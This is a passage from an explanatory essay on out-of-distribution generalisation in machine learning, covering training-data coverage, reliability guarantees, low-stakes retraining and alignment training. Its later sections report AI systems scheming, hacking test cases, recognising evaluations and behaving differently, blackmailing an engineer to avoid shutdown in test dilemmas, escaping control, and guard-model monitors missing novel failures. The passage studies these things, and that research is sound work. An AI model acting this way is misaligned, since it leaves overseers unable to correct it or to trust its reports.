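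The bracket models of Li and colleagues had no such protection, because their training data left out strings such as `)(`, which distinguishes counting from nesting with only two symbols. N may be impractically large, and nobody can calculate it without knowing the right rule. The theorem also assumes a learner that chooses the simplest rule, which real training may not do. It gives no assurance for shifts in anything other than length.

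### Guarantees without a distribution

All these guarantees assume either distributions or a fixed environment. Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method from the 1960s, needs neither. It gives every computer program that could have produced the data a weight of about 2^−K, where K is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count for more.

In a simple version with yes-or-no predictions, the learner follows the weighted majority and discards every program that predicts wrongly. Each time the learner makes a mistake, programs with at least half of the remaining weight were wrong, so the total weight falls by at least half. The total starts at no more than 1, and the right program always keeps its weight of 2^−K, so the learner can make at most K mistakes. If the right program is 1,000 bits long, the learner makes at most 1,000 mistakes, even if the data continue forever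 and change completely.

No computer can carry this out, because it would have to run every possible program, including those that never finish. The method also assumes that some program produces the right answers. Even without these problems, the bound would limit only the number of mistakes, not when they occur or how much harm they do.

Suppose a program gives the right answers until an error would be disastrous, and then gives the wrong one. If it is ten bits shorter than the right program, it has about 1,000 times the weight, and the learner may still be following it when the disastrous error comes. That error counts as just one of the 1,000 permitted mistakes. Adding an exception to a program normally makes it longer, which gives some protection. But AI safety researchers worry that a short program might contain something like an agent with its own aims, which works out the right answers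 and recognises when an error would matter. It is not known whether any such program would be short enough to outweigh the right one.

Distribution shift has no literal meaning here, because there is no training distribution. But training, where errors are harmless, still differs from use, where they may not be.

Conversely, a model can fail badly without any distribution shift. Suppose one input in 100,000 is critical, both in testing and in use, and the model fails on every critical input. It has about a 90% chance of passing 10,000 random tests without a failure. If it does, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on its failure rate, which is correct, since the true rate is 1 in 100,000. Over a billion uses, the model fails in about 10,000 critical cases, all in-distribution.

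A distribution therefore describes how often inputs occur, but not how much depends on them. A developer could include the stakes in the loss function, as Seldin does with the fire alarm, but the Hoeffding margin grows in proportion to the largest possible loss. With a house worth 3,000,000 kroner at stake, 10,000 tests would leave a margin of about 41,000 kroner per input, 20 times the cost of a false alarm. Testing critical inputs separately would be much more efficient, as long as people can identify them beforehand and the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test.

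## Whether very broad training data leaves anything out of distribution

A guarantee for a changed distribution always needs an assumption that the training data can't confirm. This would hardly matter if models no longer received unfamiliar inputs. Developers now train language models on tens of trillions of tokens, including a large part of the public internet, and some people think this has more or less solved the problem. Their argument has three premises:

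1. The training data cover nearly everything the model will receive in use.
2. On inputs that the data cover, ordinary generalisation is good enough.
3. Nothing beyond that matters.

Whether a rare failure matters depends on how much harm it can do, which cannot be determined by measuring how much the training data covers. Researchers have tested the other two premises, which are claims about data and models.

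In *statistical distribution is all you need*, Henry explains that developers trained language models on the whole internet because it "covers the broadest possible distribution". Henry's example is a model trained on a basket of apples, bananas and a few oranges, which will recognise oranges unreliably and won't be able to identify a pineapple. *Contextures* (2025), a theory of how broadly trained models learn, says that for such models "it suffices to study subpopulation shift", meaning changes in the mix of familiar inputs. If the distribution changes, people usually fine-tune the model on new data. But the same chapter calls research on robustness valuable for safety-critical uses and for fields like finance, where the data change constantly, so it doesn't support the premise that only subpopulation shift matters.

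James Betker, who trained models at OpenAI, made an even stronger case for data. He wrote that models are "truly approximating their datasets to an incredible degree", and that with enough training on the same data, nearly all of them end up at the same point (quoted in Willison, 2024). If so, developers only need to get the data right. However, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers on the same photos and found that they performed about equally well on ordinary photos but differently on pixelated ones.

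### Four meanings of "covered"

In the weakest sense, the data cover an input if it lies within the support of the training distribution. Almost any prompt meets this condition, because web text contains typos, random characters and nearly every kind of nonsense. Meeting it means little, though, because an input can be in the support without ever appearing in the data.

A more useful sense of "in distribution" is that similar inputs appear often in the training data. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Embers of autoregression* that understanding the strengths and weaknesses of language models requires considering the task they were trained on, predicting the next word of internet text. Some kinds of input are much rarer than others in that text, but even a kind that makes up one token in a million accounts for 30 million tokens in a corpus of 30 trillion. A model could learn a lot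 from those tokens, though this would barely affect its average loss.

One geometric definition counts a prediction as interpolation if the new example lies inside the convex hull of the training examples, the set of all their weighted averages. For a single number, such as height, the hull runs from the shortest person in the data to the tallest. In 2021, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that new examples almost never fall inside the hull when the data have more than about 100 dimensions, even if they come from the same source as the training examples.

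Suppose we describe each input by 100 yes-or-no attributes, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A weighted average of several examples is exactly 0 or 1 on an attribute only if all of them have that value. Averaging therefore can't produce a combination that isn't already in the data, so even a dataset with every combination except one would leave the last one outside its convex hull. Image classifiers routinely do well on test photos outside the hull of their training data, so being outside it doesn't make an input difficult.

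The most plausible version of the coverage premise is that new inputs consist of familiar parts. A board game that combines rules from chess and Go is new, but a model that has read about both games has a good chance of playing it sensibly. This works only if the model has learned how the parts combine. The network that learned modular addition had learned this, since it gave correct answers for pairs of numbers it had never seen together. The bracket models had seen both kinds of bracket thousands of times, yet they gave different answers from one another on strings where counting the brackets and checking their nesting lead to different results.

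### How many combinations a corpus can hold

A hundred yes-or-no attributes have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Suppose a corpus has 30 trillion tokens and, very generously, that every token is a complete example with a different combination. The corpus would contain about one in 42 quadrillion combinations. It could include every combination of at most 44 attributes, and doubling its size would add only one more attribute.

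The right answer rarely depends on all 100 attributes at once, which weakens the argument people sometimes make from counts like this, that training data can never cover the world. If each attribute is equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the others, any particular combination of values for ten attributes appears in about one example in 1,024. There are about 18 quadrillion such combinations, and 50,000 random examples would almost certainly contain all of them. A learner that knew which ten attributes mattered would have seen every relevant case, even though it had seen almost none of the full combinations of 100.

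Real attributes are neither independent nor evenly split. If five unrelated features each occur in one text in 1,000, all five occur together in one text in 10¹⁵, so a corpus of 30 trillion tokens probably contains no example. Attributes that always occur together also leave gaps, even if there are only two of them, as in the simplified cow example. A trillion more photos from the same source would not add a cow without grass. A broader source would, so the variety of the data matters more than its size.

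### Removing drawings from the training data

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, learns to match images from the web with their captions. Older classifiers trained on photos did badly on sketches and paintings, but CLIP did well. Either it had learned something general about objects from the variety of web photos, or its training data had included a lot of drawings.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues separated these explanations by removing the drawings from the training data (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural images, as renditions (such as drawings, paintings and simple graphics) or as ambiguous. They then trained classifiers to sort about 200 million images and kept only those that the classifiers were very confident about, which left 57 million natural images, mostly photos, and 16 million renditions.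 They also removed images of the wrong kind from the standard tests, then trained new copies of CLIP from scratch on different sets of the same size.

| 57 million training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

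Models trained without renditions were only about 40% as accurate on most rendition tests as models trained on a random sample of web images. This ratio hardly changed as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images. Some of the same researchers had earlier removed training images that closely resembled the test images, and CLIP had still done well. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that around 11 million renditions had remained in that training set.

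The model did learn something about drawings from photos. Its accuracy of 17.8% is far better than guessing among hundreds of categories, and models that had trained on more photos needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the gap to persist with much larger datasets. That is plausible given how stable the gap was, but it is also an extrapolation, because current models train on far more than 57 million images.

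People who think broad data are enough could welcome this result, since CLIP is good at drawings because the web is full of them, and they say broad data are meant to provide this kind of coverage. But this gives little reason to expect CLIP to cope with a style that the web lacks. A high score on an "out-of-distribution" test may only show that the training data already included similar examples.

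The same problem affects language models. Zhao points out that broad training makes many new settings less unusual, but also makes it hard to state which settings the data cover. In controlled experiments, a language model's benchmark scores rose as the word frequencies in its training text got closer to those in the benchmark. This suggests that many standard benchmarks are fairly close to the training distribution, which is reassuring for people whose tasks resemble the benchmarks but is little evidence about performance on other tasks.

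### Similar images are not always enough

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) found that an image's similarity to the pretraining data only weakly predicted whether a fine-tuned CLIP model would classify it correctly. They fine-tuned CLIP on some kinds of image, such as sketches and product photos, and tested it on another kind. For each test image, they searched 400 million pretraining images for the most similar one. If ordinary generalisation were good enough wherever there are data, the model should have done well on any test image that resembled a pretraining image.

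A much better predictor was how well the original model had already connected the image with its label. CLIP turns images and texts into lists of numbers, and the alignment score measures how closely the list for an image matches the list for its correct label. Teterwak and colleagues calculated this score before fine-tuning and divided the test images into a well-aligned group and a poorly aligned one:

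| Model | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood, the best single method on average | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuning that included the test's kind of image | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Part of this difference arises because the score uses the correct label, so images that the original model got wrong tend to end up in the poorly aligned group. Those images are also harder, often because the object is small, and even a model trained on the same kind of image did worse on them. But difficulty doesn't explain the whole difference, since CLIPood was 6.3 points behind that model on the well-aligned images and 18.7 points behind on the poorly aligned ones.

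The wildlife camera photos of *Terra Incognita* were the worst case. CLIPood correctly classified 19.9% of the poorly aligned ones, compared with 83.2% for a model also trained on photos from the same cameras. The animals were therefore usually recognisable, but pretraining on hundreds of millions of images was not enough for CLIPood to recognise most of them.

These results count against the premise that models generalise well to whatever inputs their training data cover, unless "cover" means that the model has learned those inputs well. In that case the premise is nearly true by definition, and no one can tell from the training data alone which inputs it applies to.

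### Distortions that the web does not contain

A different experiment favours broad training. The usual test of robustness to distortion, ImageNet-C, adds effects like blur and noise to photos. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found images with similar distortions in a large web collection, so they designed six distortions that were very unlikely to occur there. One replaces each small tile of a photo with a different picture of a similar colour, and another redraws the photo as bent vertical lines.

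They tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds and chose one of 16 categories. They compared the best model with the best person for each distortion at each strength. On three distortions, including one that covers the photo with unrelated image patches, the best model was far better. On the other three, models and people were about equal, although people beat every model on the strongest vertical-line distortion. A few years earlier, people had been much better than any model at recognising distorted images.

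The comparison slightly favours the models, because the best of 58 is likely to be more exceptional than the best of 19. Even so, broad training clearly gave these models some ability to handle images unlike any they had seen. This result is harder to explain by coverage than CLIP's success with drawings is.

A model that matches people on such images is still far from reliable. One large model classified 99.8% of undistorted photos correctly but averaged 57% across the six distortions. After fine-tuning on other photos with the same distortions, it averaged 88%. Much of the information was therefore still in the images, and the model had failed to use it because the distortions were unfamiliar. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuned model may have relied on cues that people would not use.

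Models and people also tended to make mistakes on different images. The models scored between 0 and 0.4 on a scale where 0 means their mistakes coincide with people's no more than by chance and 1 means both fail on exactly the same images. A person who finds a strange image easy therefore has only a weak reason to think the model will find it easy too.

### Proofs that no training set contained

The best evidence for broad training comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he had found it with Claude, the company's model. The proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the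 next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Another success came in September, when OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. In October, the company released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

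No training set contained these proofs, since nobody had found them. They refute the idea that models can only repeat what they have read. They also show that a model can succeed without the coverage the argument assumes, which in one way makes the case for broad training stronger than its supporters need.

The proofs do consist largely of familiar parts. Each step follows fixed rules, and the mathematical literature contains many examples of how to combine steps. In May 2026, an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article on whether AI could make discoveries like Einstein's, 张 (2026) reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, considers the result a real conceptual advance. In his view, the AI did more than search by brute force because it introduced some small new abstractions, but it also drew on ideas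 already in the literature.

Mathematics differs from most other uses of AI in two ways that make it easier for a model to go beyond its training data. Its rules never change, so there is no concept shift. And a computer can check a finished proof, so failed attempts waste only time. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of proving some theorem on each independent attempt. Over 10,000 attempts, it has a more than 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once, and the checker will identify the correct proof. If a doctor asks the same model an equally hard question and must act on a single answer that nobody can check, that answer has a 99.9% chance of being wrong. The 2026 proofs are therefore excellent evidence of what models can achieve on new problems, but much weaker evidence of how often a single answer to a new problem is right.

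### A model that knows only what people knew in 1911

In each of these cases, people had already stated the problem. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a harder test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Developers would train a language model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein presented in 1915. The training data would not contain the theory, so the model could not reproduce it from memorised text.

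In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models are good at deriving consequences from given premises, but that proposing the premises is a different task. Einstein had very few observations that called for a new theory of gravity, so Zahavy argues that finding patterns in data could not have produced one. Zahavy predicts that a language model would be "structurally incapable" of reaching Einstein's assumptions itself, though it could plausibly derive the rest of the theory from them.

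The 2026 proofs don't contradict this, because Zahavy accepts that models can prove theorems. The new construction in the Unique Games proof looks like an inventive step, though it answered a question people had already asked. "Structurally incapable" is still too strong for an argument based mainly on one historical case, and a single success on the 1911 test would refute the claim.

Attempts at such tests have mostly failed. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. According to 张, Hla gave the model physical observations from the time, along with the thought experiment about a lift that led Einstein towards general relativity. When Hla asked about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to the idea of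 light quanta, but the model could not develop the suggestion. Most of its answers only imitated the style of old physics texts.

This failure is weak evidence about today's largest models. According to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*, Hla's model had 3.3 billion parameters and trained on about 22 billion tokens, which is less than a thousandth of a modern corpus. An early cut-off date removes the answer from the training data, along with most of the text that makes current models capable. If a model with a 1911 cut-off failed, it would be hard to tell whether it was unable to make the conceptual leap or just had too little data.

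A success would also be hard to interpret. Nick Levine, an independent computer scientist, and colleagues built a model meant to contain no information from after 1930, but it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Old documents often have the wrong date, and digitisation mixes newer text in with them. Researchers would have to rule out such leaks before they could credit a model with rediscovering relativity.

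Mullainathan and colleagues avoided this problem by using simulated data. They gave a model many planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, to test whether it would infer the law of gravity. Instead, it produced a different law for each system, and all of them were wrong. This is another case of underspecification, because a large and varied set of examples was not enough to make the model find the single law that explained them all.

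### A world larger than the model

Even a corpus of everything written so far would leave out future events. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* uses this to argue that some inputs will always be beyond what a model can handle by itself. A model lacks facts from after its training, and the contents of private documents, unless somebody supplies them. An input can also differ from the training data in several ways at once, as when a doctor asks about a new drug for a group of patients who rarely appear in the data.

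The paper proposes letting the model search for information, use tools and pass difficult questions to a person, which solves part of the problem. Reading a report on a new drug and answering questions about it is a familiar task, even if many of the facts in the report are new. Searching therefore makes an unfamiliar question more familiar, provided that the model searches when it needs to and somebody has written down the answer. The model is least likely to search when its old knowledge still seems to fit. For example, if doctors have changed the recommended dose of a common drug since training, a question about the dose looks ordinary, and the model may give the outdated answer from memory.

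Khurram Javed and Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, make a more general argument, the big world hypothesis. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023) presents the hypothesis that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best way to act. Collecting more data would not remove this limit, because it comes from the size of the model.

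A model would need about 1.3 × 10³⁰ bits to store an arbitrary yes-or-no answer for every combination of 100 attributes. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Even if it trained on every combination, it could not store all the answers and would have to rely on rules much shorter than the full list.

Sometimes such rules exist, as in modular addition. The big world hypothesis is therefore partly a claim about how irregular the world is. It is probably truer of markets, politics and social life, where other people and AI systems react to what a model does, than of arithmetic.

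In an interview with Sequoia Capital, Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed conclude that models must keep updating their approximations because no fixed one will stay good enough. They have a commercial interest in this conclusion, since they founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Developers who regularly retrain their models on recent data already do something similar, but more slowly.

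Retraining can't close the gap entirely, because using a model changes the inputs it receives. Zhao describes how a model's answers influence its users, who then change their prompts, while developers use the results to adjust the next version. For instance, if a model becomes good at short programming tasks, users will soon give it longer ones. Last year's requests may cover the longer tasks poorly, even if they perfectly represented what people wanted at the time.

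## When a guarantee is needed and when learning from mistakes is enough

If people's requests keep changing, developers can keep retraining the model on the new ones. The model will make mistakes in the meantime, but these may not matter much. A spam filter doesn't need a proof that it will sort every future email correctly, because users can move a misfiled message back and the filter can learn from the correction.

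The argument that broad data make guarantees unnecessary also assumes that nothing matters except performance on inputs the data cover. Whether this is true depends on how much harm a mistake does and whether anyone can correct it in time.

### Retraining when no single decision matters much

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made this reasoning precise in 2021. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the model's average performance over a long period matters. The period has to be much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the model.

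Suppose a model makes T decisions. Let ρ be the most that one bad decision can cost, including its later consequences, and let k be the number of decisions the model makes before developers can retrain it on the results. Christiano's goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a model that does what people want, to at most about

ρ · k · √T

Suppose a bad decision costs at most $1 and developers can retrain after every 100 decisions. Without its constants, the formula allows a total loss of $100,000 over a million decisions, or 10 cents per decision. Over 100 million decisions it allows $1 million, or 1 cent per decision. The model keeps making mistakes when the inputs change, but the average loss per decision falls as the number of decisions grows.

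Bounds like this come from online learning, the theory of learners that answer, find out how well they did and adjust before continuing. The bounds hold for any sequence of inputs, so they don't require training and use to have the same distribution. However, the proofs assume that the loss is convex (roughly, shaped like a single bowl), and a neural network's loss isn't. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks anyway, which is reasonable but unproven.

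The mistake bound for Solomonoff induction offers no protection without the low-stakes assumption, which limits the harm from mistakes. If one decision could cost a billion dollars, the bound would allow an average loss of $100 million per decision over the first million decisions.

### Small, reversible and noticed

Learning from mistakes works only if the mistakes are small, people can still correct the model afterwards, and somebody notices them.

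Small mistakes can add up before anyone retrains the model. A model that answers a million questions a day and takes 30 days to retrain gives 30 million answers in that time. If a change in the world makes all of them wrong and each wrong answer costs $1, the damage is $30 million. Copies of one model all make the same mistake, which human advisers probably would not.

The second condition rules out AI systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or take control of resources from people. Once a system had done either, people might no longer be able to retrain it.

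Noticing mistakes is often the hardest part of learning from them. Christiano's argument assumes a perfect measure of how good each decision was, and he accepts that nobody has one, partly because it can take years to find out which decision was best. For example, a skin-cancer classifier may miss a tumour that no doctor finds until a year later, after the classifier has examined thousands of other patients. Christiano also warns that a world where each decision is low-stakes could still go badly wrong through thousands of small changes that people don't understand.

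### Checking an output before using it

Some mistakes do no harm because people can catch them before acting on the output. Mistakes in formal proofs are the clearest case, since a computer can reject every wrong attempt.

Most checks are less reliable. Software tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of, and a model can learn to pass them without solving the problem. Jan Leike, who works at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), recalls in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "loves hacking test cases". A check that catches 99% of errors makes harmful outputs 100 times rarer, but this helps little if the 1% it misses includes the worst ones.

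Checking the final output also doesn't prevent harm while the system is working. An AI agent with internet access could do damage while looking for a proof, even if the proof is correct.

### Options that are too dangerous to offer in training

In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes a situation where developers can't learn from mistakes, because an advanced AI has a real opportunity to do something catastrophic, such as escaping human control for good. He calls inputs that contain such an opportunity dangerous and all others safe. Developers can't test the AI on dangerous inputs, because they might not be able to recover if it behaves badly. They have to train and test it on safe inputs and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes".

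Collecting more data of the usual kind doesn't solve this problem, because developers leave these inputs out to avoid causing the disaster. A similar problem can arise even if the AI has no bad intentions. For example, the operator of a power grid can't cause real blackouts to teach a control system to prevent them, though it can at least use a simulator.

Carlsmith doesn't think the problem is hopeless in itself. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him if given the chance, although the friend has never had one, and he points out that engineers managed the moon landing without being able to learn from failed attempts. The AI also has to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it really receives, not on every conceivable one. But he lists five things that make the problem harder for advanced AI:

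- People may be unable to tell whether complicated behaviour is good, even on safe inputs.
- They may recognise bad behaviour but fail to train it away, as still happens with jailbreaks.
- They can't collect some kinds of safe input, such as news of a technology that nobody has invented yet.
- The AI may behave well in training in order to mislead them about what it will do later.
- They don't understand how the AI works inside.

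Carlsmith worries most about the fourth, which researchers call scheming when it is part of a plan to gain power. If a well-behaved model and a scheming one are both certain to pass a test, passing it doesn't change the odds that the model is scheming, no matter how many such tests it passes.

Developers could instead try to convince the AI that it has a dangerous opportunity when it doesn't. If this worked reliably, it would solve much of the problem. But a capable AI may see that the opportunity is fake and wait for a real one. Fabricating a convincing world in which someone has cured cancer is probably harder than noticing a flaw in it. Editing the AI's internal representations might make such a scenario more convincing, but Carlsmith wouldn't count on it.

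Even an AI that isn't trying to mislead anyone might behave differently on dangerous inputs. Carlsmith illustrates this with an AI that has never met a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. Developers have trained it not to press a button that would give it more computing power, which would help with almost any task. To predict whether it will press the button when it meets a Dolphins fan, they can leave fans of the Jets, Patriots and Bills out of training and see how it behaves with them. If it leaves the button alone each time, it will very likely do the same with Dolphins fans.

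This works because one team's fans are much like another's. A real opportunity to take power may differ from every harmless situation in a way that matters, just as some people behave well until they have power over others. Success on many safe shifts is still evidence, but nobody can treat the dangerous shift as another random draw from the same collection.

### Reasons for some comfort

In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AIs will have strange drives that lead to catastrophe. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, finds strange drives plausible but is less convinced that they make catastrophe nearly certain.

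His main reason is that rejecting dangerous options leaves more room for error than running the world well. An AI that reshapes the world to fit its goals needs almost exactly the right goals, whereas one that follows instructions only has to recognise which actions are off limits. He compares this to a model that can recognise a cat in an unusual photo even if its idea of a cat differs somewhat from ours. The difference would matter more if the model tried to create the most cat-like image possible.

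Carlsmith also argues that people who count an AI's bad behaviour in new situations as evidence should count its good behaviour too, and there has been a lot of it. Finally, the step from safe to dangerous inputs may not have to be big. Developers could improve an AI's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, then test it thoroughly at its new level before using it more widely. They could also keep checking and training it on a random sample of its real work. A dangerous opportunity might then arise only because nobody is checking that case, and the input would look just like those in training.

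The comparison with image classifiers is less reassuring than Carlsmith suggests. Some vision transformers lost more than half their accuracy on wildlife photos from new camera locations, and an AI that was as unreliable at recognising forbidden actions would be alarming. However, language models are trained much more broadly, and an AI can misunderstand an instruction without trying to seize power. Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI that might destroy the world must be far more reliable than an image model, and he calls the prospect of depending on AIs with strange drives "extremely scary".

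### Broadening the training set

Seth Herd, who spent two decades studying neural networks as models of the brain, proposes that training include the decisions that matter most. Developers could write scenarios in which an AI has to decide whether to evade human control, or what to do if it gets the chance to run the world. They could also vary details that shouldn't affect the decision, such as the setting and the length of the text.

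Herd compares this to teaching a network to recognise forks. A network that has seen forks with three and five prongs will probably recognise one with four. It is more likely to fail on a fork with two prongs, especially a wooden one photographed from below. Adding some odd forks to the training set makes such failures less likely. He expects broader alignment training to help in a similar way, but not to solve the whole problem.

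The main objection is that a model may recognise the scenarios as artificial. The training data then fit two rules, "turn down dangerous options" and "turn down dangerous options in anything that looks like a test". This is underspecification again, and more scenarios won't distinguish the rules if they all look artificial.

A commenter discussing the proposal objected that Anthropic seemed to have tried it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ended up with a model that was better at recognising tests. Neel Nanda writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the model scored 0% for misalignment in Anthropic's tests because it recognised that it was being tested.

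Leike gives a more encouraging account of a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic found and removed a dataset that was making the model suspect it was being tested, and the finished model suspected this less and behaved better. Leike thinks that recognising tests explains only a small part of the recent improvement in behaviour.

### Good examples and good reasons

Anthropic has also measured how far alignment training carries over from one kind of situation to another. Its tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where, for example, it could blackmail an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of data and recorded how often it misbehaved across three such tests:

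| Training data | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

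Around 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar dilemmas made surprisingly little difference. Adding the reasons for the behaviour helped much more.

However, Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, in which another AI tries to provoke bad behaviour in many different situations. Such training is risky because it removes the warning sign without removing much of the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

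The advice data differ much more from the tests, because the model only discusses a dilemma that a user describes, while in the tests it has to act itself. Yet training on the advice data worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the tests. The resulting model also did best in an older version of the audits.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on fictional stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not written to address blackmail. The benefits of such documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

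One plausible reason is that an example of good behaviour fits more rules than an explanation of that behaviour does. *Model Spec Midtraining* by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) supports this. Two models given identical alignment training could come to hold different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they had been trained on beforehand.

The quality of the advice data also mattered. Claude rewrote each answer to bring it closer to the constitution, and without this step the model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%. Anthropic also compared many datasets on the same tests, so the best result may partly reflect picking the dataset that scored best on them. Kutasov and colleagues say that even a score of 0% does not guarantee safety.

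Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team was less positive. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results, which show that some methods improved older models on particular tests and audits, but not that alignment training usually generalises.

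### Monitors that miss new kinds of failure

If a model's behaviour may not carry over to new situations, a second model can monitor it for failures. Companies already use guard models, which read conversations and flag unsafe ones. But a guard model also learns from examples, so it may miss the unfamiliar failures that people most need to notice.

This is hard to test with commercial guard models because their training data may include almost any known failure. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own and left seven kinds of failure out of the training data. Their benchmark is called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

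They also tried adding two detectors of unusual conversations. One measures how badly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text. The other measures how far the guard model's internal activity is from its usual range on safe conversations. The table gives the share of failures that each system caught when it was set to flag 1% of familiar, safe conversations:

| Failure | Guard model | Guard model with both detectors |
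|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery and agreement | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Secret use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lies about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Feng and colleagues report averages of 38.8% and 45.7%, but these include the familiar failures. Their figures for the seven unfamiliar kinds alone average 31% and 39%. Commercial guard models have been trained on far more kinds of failure, so these results don't estimate how those models would perform. They do show that a monitor can perform very well on familiar failures and still miss nearly all failures of another kind.

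More varied training data helped only in some cases. Feng and colleagues added six of the seven kinds to the guard model's training set and tested it on the seventh. When the seventh was scheming or secret tool use, the model caught more of it than six separately trained guard models did between them. For most of the other kinds, it did no better.

The detectors also raised many false alarms. When Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the guard model with both detectors flagged 97.8% of them. With only the detector of unusual internal activity, it flagged 98.4%, but this fell to 7.6% once the detector was given 20 harmless Swahili examples. Developers can learn from false alarms because they do little harm and are soon noticed, whereas a missed failure may do more harm and go unnoticed for longer.

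### Forecasting failures that testing has not found

A failure can also go unnoticed in testing because it is rare. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a question that gets a safe answer once might get a harmful one the next time. The researchers estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each test question, which gives more information than the rule of three uses, namely whether a single answer to each question was harmful.

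They then look at how p, the highest of these probabilities among n questions, rises with n. They find that −log p shrinks by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a one in 10⁶ chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10⁴ chance. In base 10, −log p has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 questions and 1.8 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 questions would then have a 1.7% chance of getting a harmful answer, even though a test with 1,000 questions would probably have found none.

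Jones and colleagues tested this on questions that ask for dangerous chemical or biological information. Using 900 questions to predict the highest risk among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all their test sizes, the figure was 72%. About a third of the forecasts were too low, and a low forecast gives false reassurance.

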